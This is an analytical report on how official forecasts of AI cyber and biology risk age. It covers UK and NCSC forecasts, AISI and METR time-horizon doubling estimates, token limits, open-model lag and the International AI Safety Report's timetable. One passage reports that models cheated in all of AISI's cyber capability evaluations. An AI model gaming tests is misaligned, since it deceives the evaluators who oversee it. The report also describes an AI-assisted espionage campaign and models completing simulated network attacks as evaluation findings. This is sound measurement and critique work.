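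Tests without human participants can keep pace with model releases, but they measure something different from tests with participants. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in the hardest questions, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks. Newer tests increasingly leave out the novice. For example, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own.

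AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) concerns specialised programs, such as those that predict the structure of proteins. Some developers withhold details of these tools to limit misuse, but this would not work if an agent could rebuild the tools from published papers. In 2023 the government noted that frontier models could make such tools easier to use, but it did not discuss agents that might recreate them.

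Old findings still circulate as current ones. On 13 October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported the warning alongside an AISI finding that models still struggled with a design task. The description matches AISI's December 2025 report, but a reader could easily think it described the models of autumn 2026.

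### What an accurate update would have said

By the end of 2025, an update should have reported that AI gave novices substantial help with written biology tasks beyond what the internet offered, and that the best models outscored PhD-level experts on many questions about laboratory work. It should also have said that nobody had published a large laboratory trial, and that three leading developers could not rule out serious help to novices. The update should have dropped the phrase "still limited" because, although no study had shown it to be false, the reasons for believing it had weakened a great deal since early 2024.

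An update in December 2026 could be more reassuring about earlier models, saying that those of mid-2025 gave novices in a laboratory modest help at most, and much less than experts had expected from the models' test scores. It would have to name those models, because no comparable trial covers the models of late 2026, and the reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect these newer models to help more. Similarly, the available studies would still support the 2023 sentence if the government had written "GPT-4" instead of "current systems".

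The update should also treat different users separately, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends. A lone beginner gains information but still lacks skill and equipment, whereas an organised group can pool both. Trained biologists may gain the most in absolute terms. For its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists on written plans. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts.

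There is much less evidence on chemistry. The government's "still limited" judgment also covered chemical weapons, but nearly all the controlled studies with people concern biology. An update on chemistry would have to rely mainly on question sets. These show that models can answer more chemistry questions correctly than in 2023, but how much models would help a would-be attacker is almost as unclear as it was then.

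## Forecasts with an end date: the UK's 2023 predictions to 2025

The October 2023 judgments on AI agents and biology described the systems of that time, with no indication of when readers should stop relying on those judgments. Annex B, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, consists mostly of forecasts that end in 2025, which should make them easier to check.

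### From words to probabilities

The government forecast only as far as 2025 because it found the risks hard to assess. Progress was fast, researchers disagreed about how to measure models, and the models could do many different things. The government drew on published and new research, expert opinion and intelligence assessments, but it gave no source for any particular forecast. An outsider who reads a new study therefore can't tell whether it undermines a forecast or whether officials had already considered the same facts.

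Annex B does say what its words mean. It includes a "probability yardstick", a scale of the kind British intelligence analysts use:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Unlikely" can mean a higher chance than many readers would guess. A hospital told that an attack is "unlikely" might do nothing, but it would probably prepare if told the chance was one in three.

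The end date is less clear than the probabilities, because "by 2025" could mean by the first or last day of that year. The scores below use the end of 2025, which gives each predicted event the most time to happen.

### Six forecasts scored

| Forecast in Annex B | Probability | What had happened by the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" | 25–35% | Attackers had automated most of one campaign, but people still made the key decisions | Held, on a strict reading of "fully" |
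| Open models are "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial ones | 10–20% | The best open models were four to eight months behind | Held |
| "Higher performing, larger LLMs will almost certainly be released" | 95–100% | Far more capable models had come out, though developers kept many of their sizes secret | Right on performance; size is harder to check |
| Criminals are "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with AI | None given | Attackers were using AI for basic malware | Probably held, but "novel" has no definition |
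| Digital risks are the most likely to appear and will have the highest impact | None given | AI-assisted espionage had occurred; evidence of political and physical harm was weaker | Probably right on likelihood; nobody has measured impact |
| AI is "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" | None given | Attackers mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods | Held |

A common way to score a forecast that has a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. For "unlikely", take 0.30, the middle of the band:

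- If the event did not happen, the score is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09.
- If it did happen, the score is (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so 0.09 is respectable.

Given the verdicts in the table, the forecast about open models scores about 0.02 and the one about larger models scores almost zero. The average for the three forecasts with numbers is about 0.04. This excellent average is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because more capable models were close to certain in 2023 and three forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster by. Testing whether the government's "unlikely" means about 30% would require collecting dozens of its "unlikely" forecasts and checking whether roughly three in ten came true.

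The average also depends heavily on the verdict that AI had not fully automated hacking by the end of 2025. With the opposite verdict, the average would be 0.17 instead of 0.04.

The forecast about open models is the clearest of the six, because researchers can run the same tests on open and closed models. The AI Security Institute's estimate that open models trail by four to eight months combines two measures. Open models were about four months behind on a general index of AI capabilities and up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons. The gap had narrowed for a year and a half before January 2025. After that, estimates of its size varied with the test. The government was right that open models would stay behind, but a reader could easily have expected a lag much longer than a few months.

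### Forecasts without a probability

The government wrote only that criminals were "less likely" to succeed with malware, apparently in comparison with fraud, impersonation and the other crimes it had just listed. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation". It expected AI to improve existing techniques up to 2027 rather than create new kinds of threat.

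A case in *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, shows why "novel" needs a definition. The report describes a criminal who had about a dozen AI agents write and test malware, then used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos judged that the techniques were not new but that the agents had cut weeks of work to days. If "novel" means a new kind of attack, the case fits the government's forecast. If it means new code that security software has not seen before, the criminal did create it. The case may also date from 2026, which would put it outside the forecast period.

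The ranking of risks is harder to score. By the end of 2025 there was a documented espionage campaign that relied heavily on AI, while the largest laboratory trial had found that AI gave novices modest help at most. On politics, AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, chatbots increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation almost exactly as much as web search did. AISI adds that other studies have found otherwise. The experiment also tested people who were looking for information, not people targeted with fake videos.

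Annex B also hedges its ranking of the risks. It says that digital risks will have the highest impact to 2025, but a few lines later it says that political risks will become "as significant as digital risks". One of these sentences would have been correct whether digital risks ranked first or political risks matched them.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI adds to the damage from cyber attacks. The NCSC's review of the year to August 2026 cited research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). That figure covers attacks with and without AI.

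The forecast that AI would mainly amplify existing risks has held up best. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the NCSC's review still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and tricking people. These figures are compatible with heavy use of AI, because a password-stealing email written by AI still counts as a familiar method. Sophos' *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) similarly says that AI has mostly made attacks faster and has not led to new types of attack "at this stage". This is more believable because Sophos sells protection against such attacks, so it has little commercial reason to play down how new they are.

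In November 2026 the NCSC still expected attackers to use AI more for scaling up existing tactics than for finding new vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). The week before, governments and companies had rushed to fix flaws that AI had helped to find in a programming language behind 70% of the world's websites. That discovery doesn't contradict the NCSC's judgment, which only compares how often attackers do two things. For the same reason, the judgment gives a company little help in deciding how quickly to install security updates.

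### What would count as fully automated hacking

The government did not define what would count as AI fully automating hacking. It could mean a single unaided break-in to an unprotected computer, which is a very low standard because computer worms have spread without human direction since the 1980s. It could also mean doing everything a skilled team does against actively defended targets, which is a very high standard. A probability of 25 to 35 per cent seems too low for the first meaning and probably too high for the second. The government also did not say whether a demonstration by researchers would count or only a real attack.

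By the end of 2025, models had become much better at individual hacking tasks than at whole attacks. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, and two years later the best models completed half. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which people typically need more than ten years of experience to do.

Models did worse in AISI's cyber ranges, which are computer networks that imitate a target. One range has nine checkpoints, and AISI published results for the first three in December 2025. Models were increasingly able to reach the easiest of the three, but success rates on the other two remained low, even though AISI scored each checkpoint separately.

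The closest real-world example to automated hacking was a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Chinese spies had used its Claude Code tool to automate most elements of attacks on around 30 companies and government organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* covers both this campaign and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that people had intervened "only at critical decision points" in at least one real incident, but that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

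That supports the verdict in the table, though not conclusively. Anthropic could report on the campaign because the spies were using its product. If attackers run an open model on their own computers, no developer can watch them, and a victim may not be able to tell how much of the work a person did.

Results on simulated attacks changed quickly in 2026. One of AISI's ranges, *The Last Ones*, is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and got through 22 steps on average. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts by May. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, *Cooling Tower*, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's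 GPT-5.5 completed *The Last Ones* in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts per version, some of the rise from three successes to six could be luck. Completing *Cooling Tower* is better evidence of a real improvement. AISI concluded that its estimate of frontier AI capabilities can change noticeably with a later version of the same model, so an assessment that names a model should also name the version tested.

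These results don't show that AI has fully automated hacking. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so it didn't have to break in. AISI plans to add active defences. The results also came after 2025, so they don't count against the government's forecast. But with these results, AISI's own statement from December 2025 that models "still struggle" with realistic multi-stage attacks went out of date after about five months.

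### New editions before the old ones run out

The NCSC has set end dates more systematically. In January 2024, three months after Annex B, it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. It judged that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" and that malware development would continue to rely on human expertise in the near term.

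It also divided its forecast by type of attacker and stage of attack. For malware and similar tools, for example, it expected minimal uplift for organised criminals, moderate uplift for novices "from low base", and a realistic possibility of uplift for the most capable states. If new evidence shows that novices gain more than this, the NCSC can correct that one entry. Annex B's sentence is much harder to update this precisely because it covers hacking as a whole.

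The NCSC published its forecast to 2027 in May 2025, about eight months before the two-year period ended. Its judgment on automation had the same probability word as the government's in 2023, but clearer wording:

| | Annex B, October 2023 | NCSC, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI would have to do | "fully automate computer hacking" | "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" |
| Probability | Unlikely | Unlikely |
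| End date | 2025 | 2027 |

The NCSC's forecast is about "end-to-end" and "advanced" attacks, so it doesn't cover simulations in which the model already has access, or simple worms. The NCSC added that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop", so an advanced attack without any skilled person involved would contradict the forecast. The campaign that Anthropic reported six months later does not contradict it, because people still made the critical decisions.

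Both documents use the word "unlikely", but two "unlikely" forecasts in a row can amount to even odds. Suppose the chance of full automation was 30% in the first period and, if it had not happened by then, 30% again in the second. The chance that it happens in one of the two is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. This is only an illustration, because the real periods overlap and the wording of the forecasts differs.

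The NCSC revised its assessment again in November 2026, 18 months after the previous edition. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* makes projections to 2028. The NCSC had begun using that end date in June, when its chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a speech on threats to critical infrastructure.

Coverage of that speech shows how easily the yardstick's terms can be confused. The NCSC judged that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known weaknesses in the old technology that runs much of Britain's infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* gives the probability as "highly likely", while RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the institute that hosted the speech, gives it as "likely". On the yardstick, "highly likely" means an 80 to 90 per cent chance and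 "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent. Printing the number beside the word each time would make this mistake harder to make.

### Whether an end date protects readers

With an end date, a reader in 2026 can see that a forecast to 2025 has expired, and the publisher has a reason to replace the document. The NCSC did so twice before the old period had ended. But its 2025 edition covers only cyber intrusion, not influence operations, so it does not update Annex B's forecasts about politics.

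A forecast's end date is much less useful for judging whether the forecast is still sound before then. The government based its forecast about hacking partly on the claim that experiments in using AI to find vulnerabilities and avoid detection were "significantly less mature at this stage", which had no end date of its own. By May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to look for vulnerabilities, and that this would highly likely become the most significant use of AI in cyber attacks. The forecast had seven months left to run, but one of the reasons for it was out of date.

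Readers may also assume that the evidence is newer than it is. The minister Pat McFadden described the NCSC's May 2025 assessment as an intelligence assessment that the government was declassifying, according to Tech Monitor, so officials may have finished the underlying work some time earlier. The NCSC gives a publication date and an end date but no evidence cut-off, so outsiders can't tell which models it considered.

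The NCSC used a different safeguard in its January 2024 edition. The forecast assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", meaning AI that transforms society. The NCSC said this assumption "should be kept under review" because a breakthrough could change its view of malware and of attacks on unknown vulnerabilities. Readers can use this assumption to see that the forecast may be out of date before its end date, but only if somebody checks it, and the NCSC did not say who would do so or what would count as a breakthrough. A test result would be easier to check, so the NCSC could, for example, commit to reviewing its forecast as soon as a model completes one of AISI's ranges.

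At the start of December 2026, about a month after the latest assessment came out, the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The post may not contradict any forecast in the November assessment, but a company that relied only on that assessment until 2028 would have missed the warning.

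## Why official estimates of the rate of progress also expire

Official estimates of the rate of progress can also go out of date within months. They should last longer than a snapshot of current capabilities, because readers can use them to estimate where a capability stands long after the report came out. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026, AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months and added that two models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already gone well beyond both trends.

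At December's doubling time of eight months, task length grows 2.8-fold in a year and 8-fold in two years. At May's 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold in a year and about 34-fold in two. A company that based a two-year plan on December's figure would have expected less than a quarter of the growth that May's figure implies.

### From expert times to a doubling time

AISI took its method from METR. The method starts with a set of narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises where a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed cyber experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

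Each model then attempts the tasks in a simple scaffold, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. To turn the success rates into a time horizon, the method fits a curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a form equivalent to this:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β describes how sharply the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which AISI uses for its headline figure:

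80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, METR's 12-hour estimate of the 50% horizon corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon at 16 minutes. That estimate applies only to tasks like AISI's, run in AISI's scaffold with 2.5 million tokens.

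The last step is to plot the horizons of the most capable models at each date against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. The slope of that curve on a logarithmic scale gives the doubling time. If one model has a horizon of 16 minutes and another, released 9.4 months later, has a horizon of 64 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every 4.7 months. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model and says it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

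### Why eight months became 4.7

AISI described the change as an acceleration, but the two published estimates also differ in other ways:

| | Published December 2025 | Published May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Roughly 8 months, as an upper bound | 4.7 months |
| Start of the series | Early 2023 | Late 2024 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Length of tasks | Experts' estimates | Over a third timed, the rest estimated |

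The success rate does not explain the difference, because AISI later said its November 2025 estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. The start date might explain some of it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in late 2024, and a series that starts there leaves out the slower earlier years. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the period measured. It is seven months for the period since 2019, but possibly four months for 2024 alone, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

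People can easily repeat a rate without the period it applies to. In November 2026, Newsroom America wrote that METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months, a rate that METR had suggested only for 2024.

The words "upper bound" are also easy to drop when quoting an estimate. An upper bound on a doubling time means that progress is at least that fast and may be faster. AISI included these words beside the chart in its December report but left them out of the summary, where most readers would have found the number. Progress did turn out to be faster than the estimate.

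AISI made its 4.7-month estimate in February but published it in May. For about three months, the latest public figure was one AISI had already replaced internally. By the time AISI published the new estimate, two models had exceeded it.

### How stable the estimate was

To check whether the 4.7-month doubling time depended on any single model, AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn, and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also estimated the doubling time from METR's software results at 80% success, and got 4.2 months for the period since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview lowered this only to 4.0 months.

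The agreement between AISI's and METR's estimates is encouraging, but the estimates are not fully independent, because both organisations use the same method and some of METR's tasks are cybersecurity tasks. METR also had no published time horizon for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that broke AISI's trend.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the trend in more detail by allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

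Doubling times are more robust because they depend only on the ratio between horizons. If every expert time is double what it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. A percentage error that grows with task length does not cancel. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would finish them unusually quickly. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

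These checks did not make the 4.7-month figure a good forecast. It barely depended on any one model up to February, but the next two models AISI reported on were far off the trend it implied.

### Only six long tasks

AISI cannot say how far the two models exceeded the trend, because its tasks were too short. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

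To estimate a horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails. If a model never fails the longest tasks, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours. Passing six long tasks gives only a rough lower limit on the horizon. Suppose each task had an 80% chance of being one the model always solves and a 20% chance of being one it never solves. The model would still get a perfect score about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power).

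METR had the same problem even after it enlarged its set of tasks. At the end of January 2026, it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A little over three months later, on 8 May, it added its warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Results become sensitive to small choices before a test runs out of hard tasks entirely. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been nine hours instead of 12, even though the model would have done strictly better. This is because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it stays above 50% for longer, and there are too few long tasks to correct it. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public would also lower the model's horizon, to just over seven hours.

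Such errors affect the newest models most, so they can change the doubling time as well as the horizons. The statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had raised the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. Cheating could also make progress look faster than it is, if newer models cheat more and testers don't catch it. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

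By late 2026, models were also reaching the top of other cyber tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports average success of 100% in two categories of narrow tasks, but only 52% on tasks about evading detection. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run. METR responded with much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still warn in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

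### How the token limit affects the trend

AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens because it makes models from different years comparable, and because without it the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their horizons. But a low limit also makes models look weaker than they are, especially new ones.

AISI and Irregular had found signs of this in March 2026. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size took twice as many tokens as the last. An average run at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10, which is trivial for an attacker with one valuable target. A tester pays much more, because a reliable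 estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, measured what the limit does to the trend. It concerns test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens had these effects on 80% horizons for cyber tasks:

- One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.
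- The horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.
- For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend became about 60% steeper.

A 60% steeper trend means 1.6 times as many doublings in the same period. The same correction would shorten AISI's estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different periods, but the change would be proportionally almost as large as the change from eight months to 4.7.

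The trend steepens because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Earlier models often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly made a run more expensive. With more tokens, newer models solve harder tasks and do so more consistently. However, they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and hour-long tasks needed millions. Work that would take a week needs billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those best separate new models from old ones. The relationship between task length and token use is loose, though. Mythos Preview finished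 all six of AISI's longest tasks with no more than 2.5 million tokens each.

The 14-hour figure calls for some caution because it appears to extend beyond the tasks in AISI's suite, the longest of which took 12 hours in May. The figure also probably depends partly on the strength of the penalty in AISI's penalised fit, a method that discourages extreme curves. A low limit understates the model's ability, and raising it brings the horizon closer to what an attacker could achieve but may push it beyond what AISI's test can measure.

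An assessor also can't apply the same correction to every kind of capability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. All ten models tested on cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

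Software engineering was in between. AISI reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. But published software tests often allow more than 1 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from about 16 million, the top of the usual range, to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points.

Extra computing power may help especially on the cyber tasks because the model found out whether each answer was correct and could try again. AISI expects it to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by testing whether an attack succeeds. It may help less where feedback is slow or missing, as it often is in laboratory work.

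### The lag of open-weight models

AISI also estimates how far open-weight models trail the best closed models on cyber tests, a lag that defenders can treat as preparation time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

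AISI calculates the lag between open and closed models by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, a lag of four months. On the longer cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of seven months.

Another leading open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On one of the ranges it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at the time. Its lag on that range was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline figure. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer of them.

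The published estimates of the gap show little of the narrowing because AISI kept its 2025 cyber results internal until July 2026. AISI's December 2025 estimate of four to eight months did not come from cyber tests. In June 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that a senior AISI official put the gap at five to seven months. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months.

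Open models can also fall further behind in ability while their lag in months shrinks, if the frontier speeds up. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every eight months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On these figures, the gap in ability was slightly wider in 2026 despite the shorter lag. The comparison is rough, because AISI did not calculate the lag from time horizons.

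The method can also measure a lag only after an open model has caught up. When GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been out since April and no open model had matched them. AISI says its result does not predict whether future open models will repeat the jumps in capability that those two models made. A defender who estimates when an open model will match Mythos Preview by adding four to seven months to its release date is assuming that open models will repeat them.

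The token limit also matters here because models differ in price. A cyber range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore give an open model many more tokens than a closed one. AISI found that open models matched the same closed models at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million, but it gave both the same limit each time.

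### What to publish with a rate

Statements about what models can currently do go out of date fastest. A statement that the best models have a two-hour time horizon can be outdated by the next release. AISI's estimate of the doubling time lasted only a little longer, from November to February, and the estimate that replaced it lasted until April. Statements about the direction of the trend have held up best. In May AISI wrote that the length of cyber tasks had doubled "on the order of months, not years", which is true whether the doubling time is 8, 4.7 or 2.9 months.

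In June, the cyber security agencies of Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similarly warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). A statement this broad will probably stay true for a long time. It gives organisations a reason to review their defences often, but it doesn't help them judge whether those defences will still be adequate next spring.

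A precise rate is more useful if other people can correct it. For that, they need:

- each model's exact version and release date, and its success rate on each task
- the expert time for each task, and whether someone measured or estimated it
- the token limit, preferably with results at several limits
- the success threshold, the start date and the rule for deciding which models count as the frontier
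- the number of long tasks, and how often the newest models fail them
- the date of the newest model considered

Readers can use the number of failures on long tasks to judge whether a test can still measure the rate of progress. Once the newest models hardly ever fail, it no longer can, even if the publisher has not yet said so. Fithian similarly recommends that readers interpret time horizons together with plots that show how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI.

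METR already publishes its analysis code, raw data, and a dated log of new measurements and corrections, which is why ErnestScribbler could recalculate METR's trend. AISI has a stronger reason for secrecy, because details of its riskier tests could help attackers. But it could publish task lengths and success rates without describing the tasks, which would reveal little that attackers could use. Outsiders could then check the estimate and see how much it changes with a different start date or threshold. They still could not test new models on the private tasks, so AISI would have to keep adding those results.

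## How an annual report is overtaken, and what interim updates add

AISI replaced its estimate of the doubling time within three months, but it was revising one number from its own tests. The International AI Safety Report is much harder to revise. About 100 experts contribute to each edition, governments nominate most of the panel that advises the writers, and the report covers topics from cyber attacks to jobs. In October 2025 the writers began publishing Key Updates, short, focused reports between full editions.

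### A timetable built around summits

The countries at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support the report, and Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The series so far:

| Date | Publication | Time since the previous one | Summit that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | – | Seoul, the same month |
| 29 January 2025 | First full report | About 8 months | Paris, February 2025 |
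| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | 259 days | None |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | 41 days | None |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | 70 days | India, later that month |

A summit gives the writers a firm deadline and an audience of ministers. According to the official press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the second edition was meant to inform discussions at the summit in India. But summit dates don't depend on when developers release new models, so it is partly luck how well the evidence describes the latest systems when ministers read it.

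The updates were also unevenly spaced. The first Key Update came eight and a half months after the first full report, and a second Key Update and a new edition followed within 16 weeks.

As of early December 2026, ten months after the 2026 edition came out, it appears to have had no Key Update, and no date for a third edition seems to be public. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised its page for the *Second key update* (2025) in June 2026, and the page still lists that November 2025 document as the second of two. If the third edition also comes out in February, the 2026 edition may be replaced without ever having been updated.

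### Where the time goes

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was published 55 days after its writing period ended on 5 December 2024. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on evidence published before December 2025 and came out about nine weeks after that cutoff. The UK government added Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish translations of the first edition's summary on 18 February 2025, 75 days after the writing of that edition ended.

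Most of the work comes before the cut-off. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. A team of more than 30 people wrote the drafts, and outside specialists reviewed the early ones. A consolidated draft then went to the expert panel, a group of senior researchers, about 30 civil society organisations, and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers considered all the comments before finishing the report.

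Some of the text may therefore be older than the cut-off suggests. The writers could add a study from late November, but they may not have gone back over every paragraph that reviewers had approved in the autumn.

Research also takes time to publish, which adds to the report's own delay. For example, the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices came out 15 days after the second edition. If the next edition appears in February 2027, the series will first cover that trial about 18 months after the last participant left the laboratory.

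The expert panel probably takes less time than its size suggests, because its members only give technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the content, so they don't have to negotiate each sentence with 30 governments. Dropping the panel would save some time, but the report would lose much of its value as a reference baseline. With the panel, a regulator in Kenya and a developer in China can both start from a document that their own country's nominee has checked.

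That advantage has already shrunk. The United States nominated a member of the panel for the 2025 report but is not among the 29 countries listed in the 2026 edition. Most of the developers whose models appear in these assessments are American.

### The Chair's note on o3

The first full report was out of date before publication, and Bengio acknowledged this in its opening pages. After it was written, OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a two-page Chair's note reporting that o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one test of abstract reasoning, it achieved a result that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

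The note also mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. So the document has two evidence cut-offs, 5 December for the main text and some time in January for the note. Because the note was only two pages by one person, it could be written with a lag of less than a month.

OpenAI had not released o3, and there was no public information about how it performed on open-ended work. Bengio wrote that the results neither confirmed nor ruled out major new risks, but he told readers to approach all the report's risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since the report was written".

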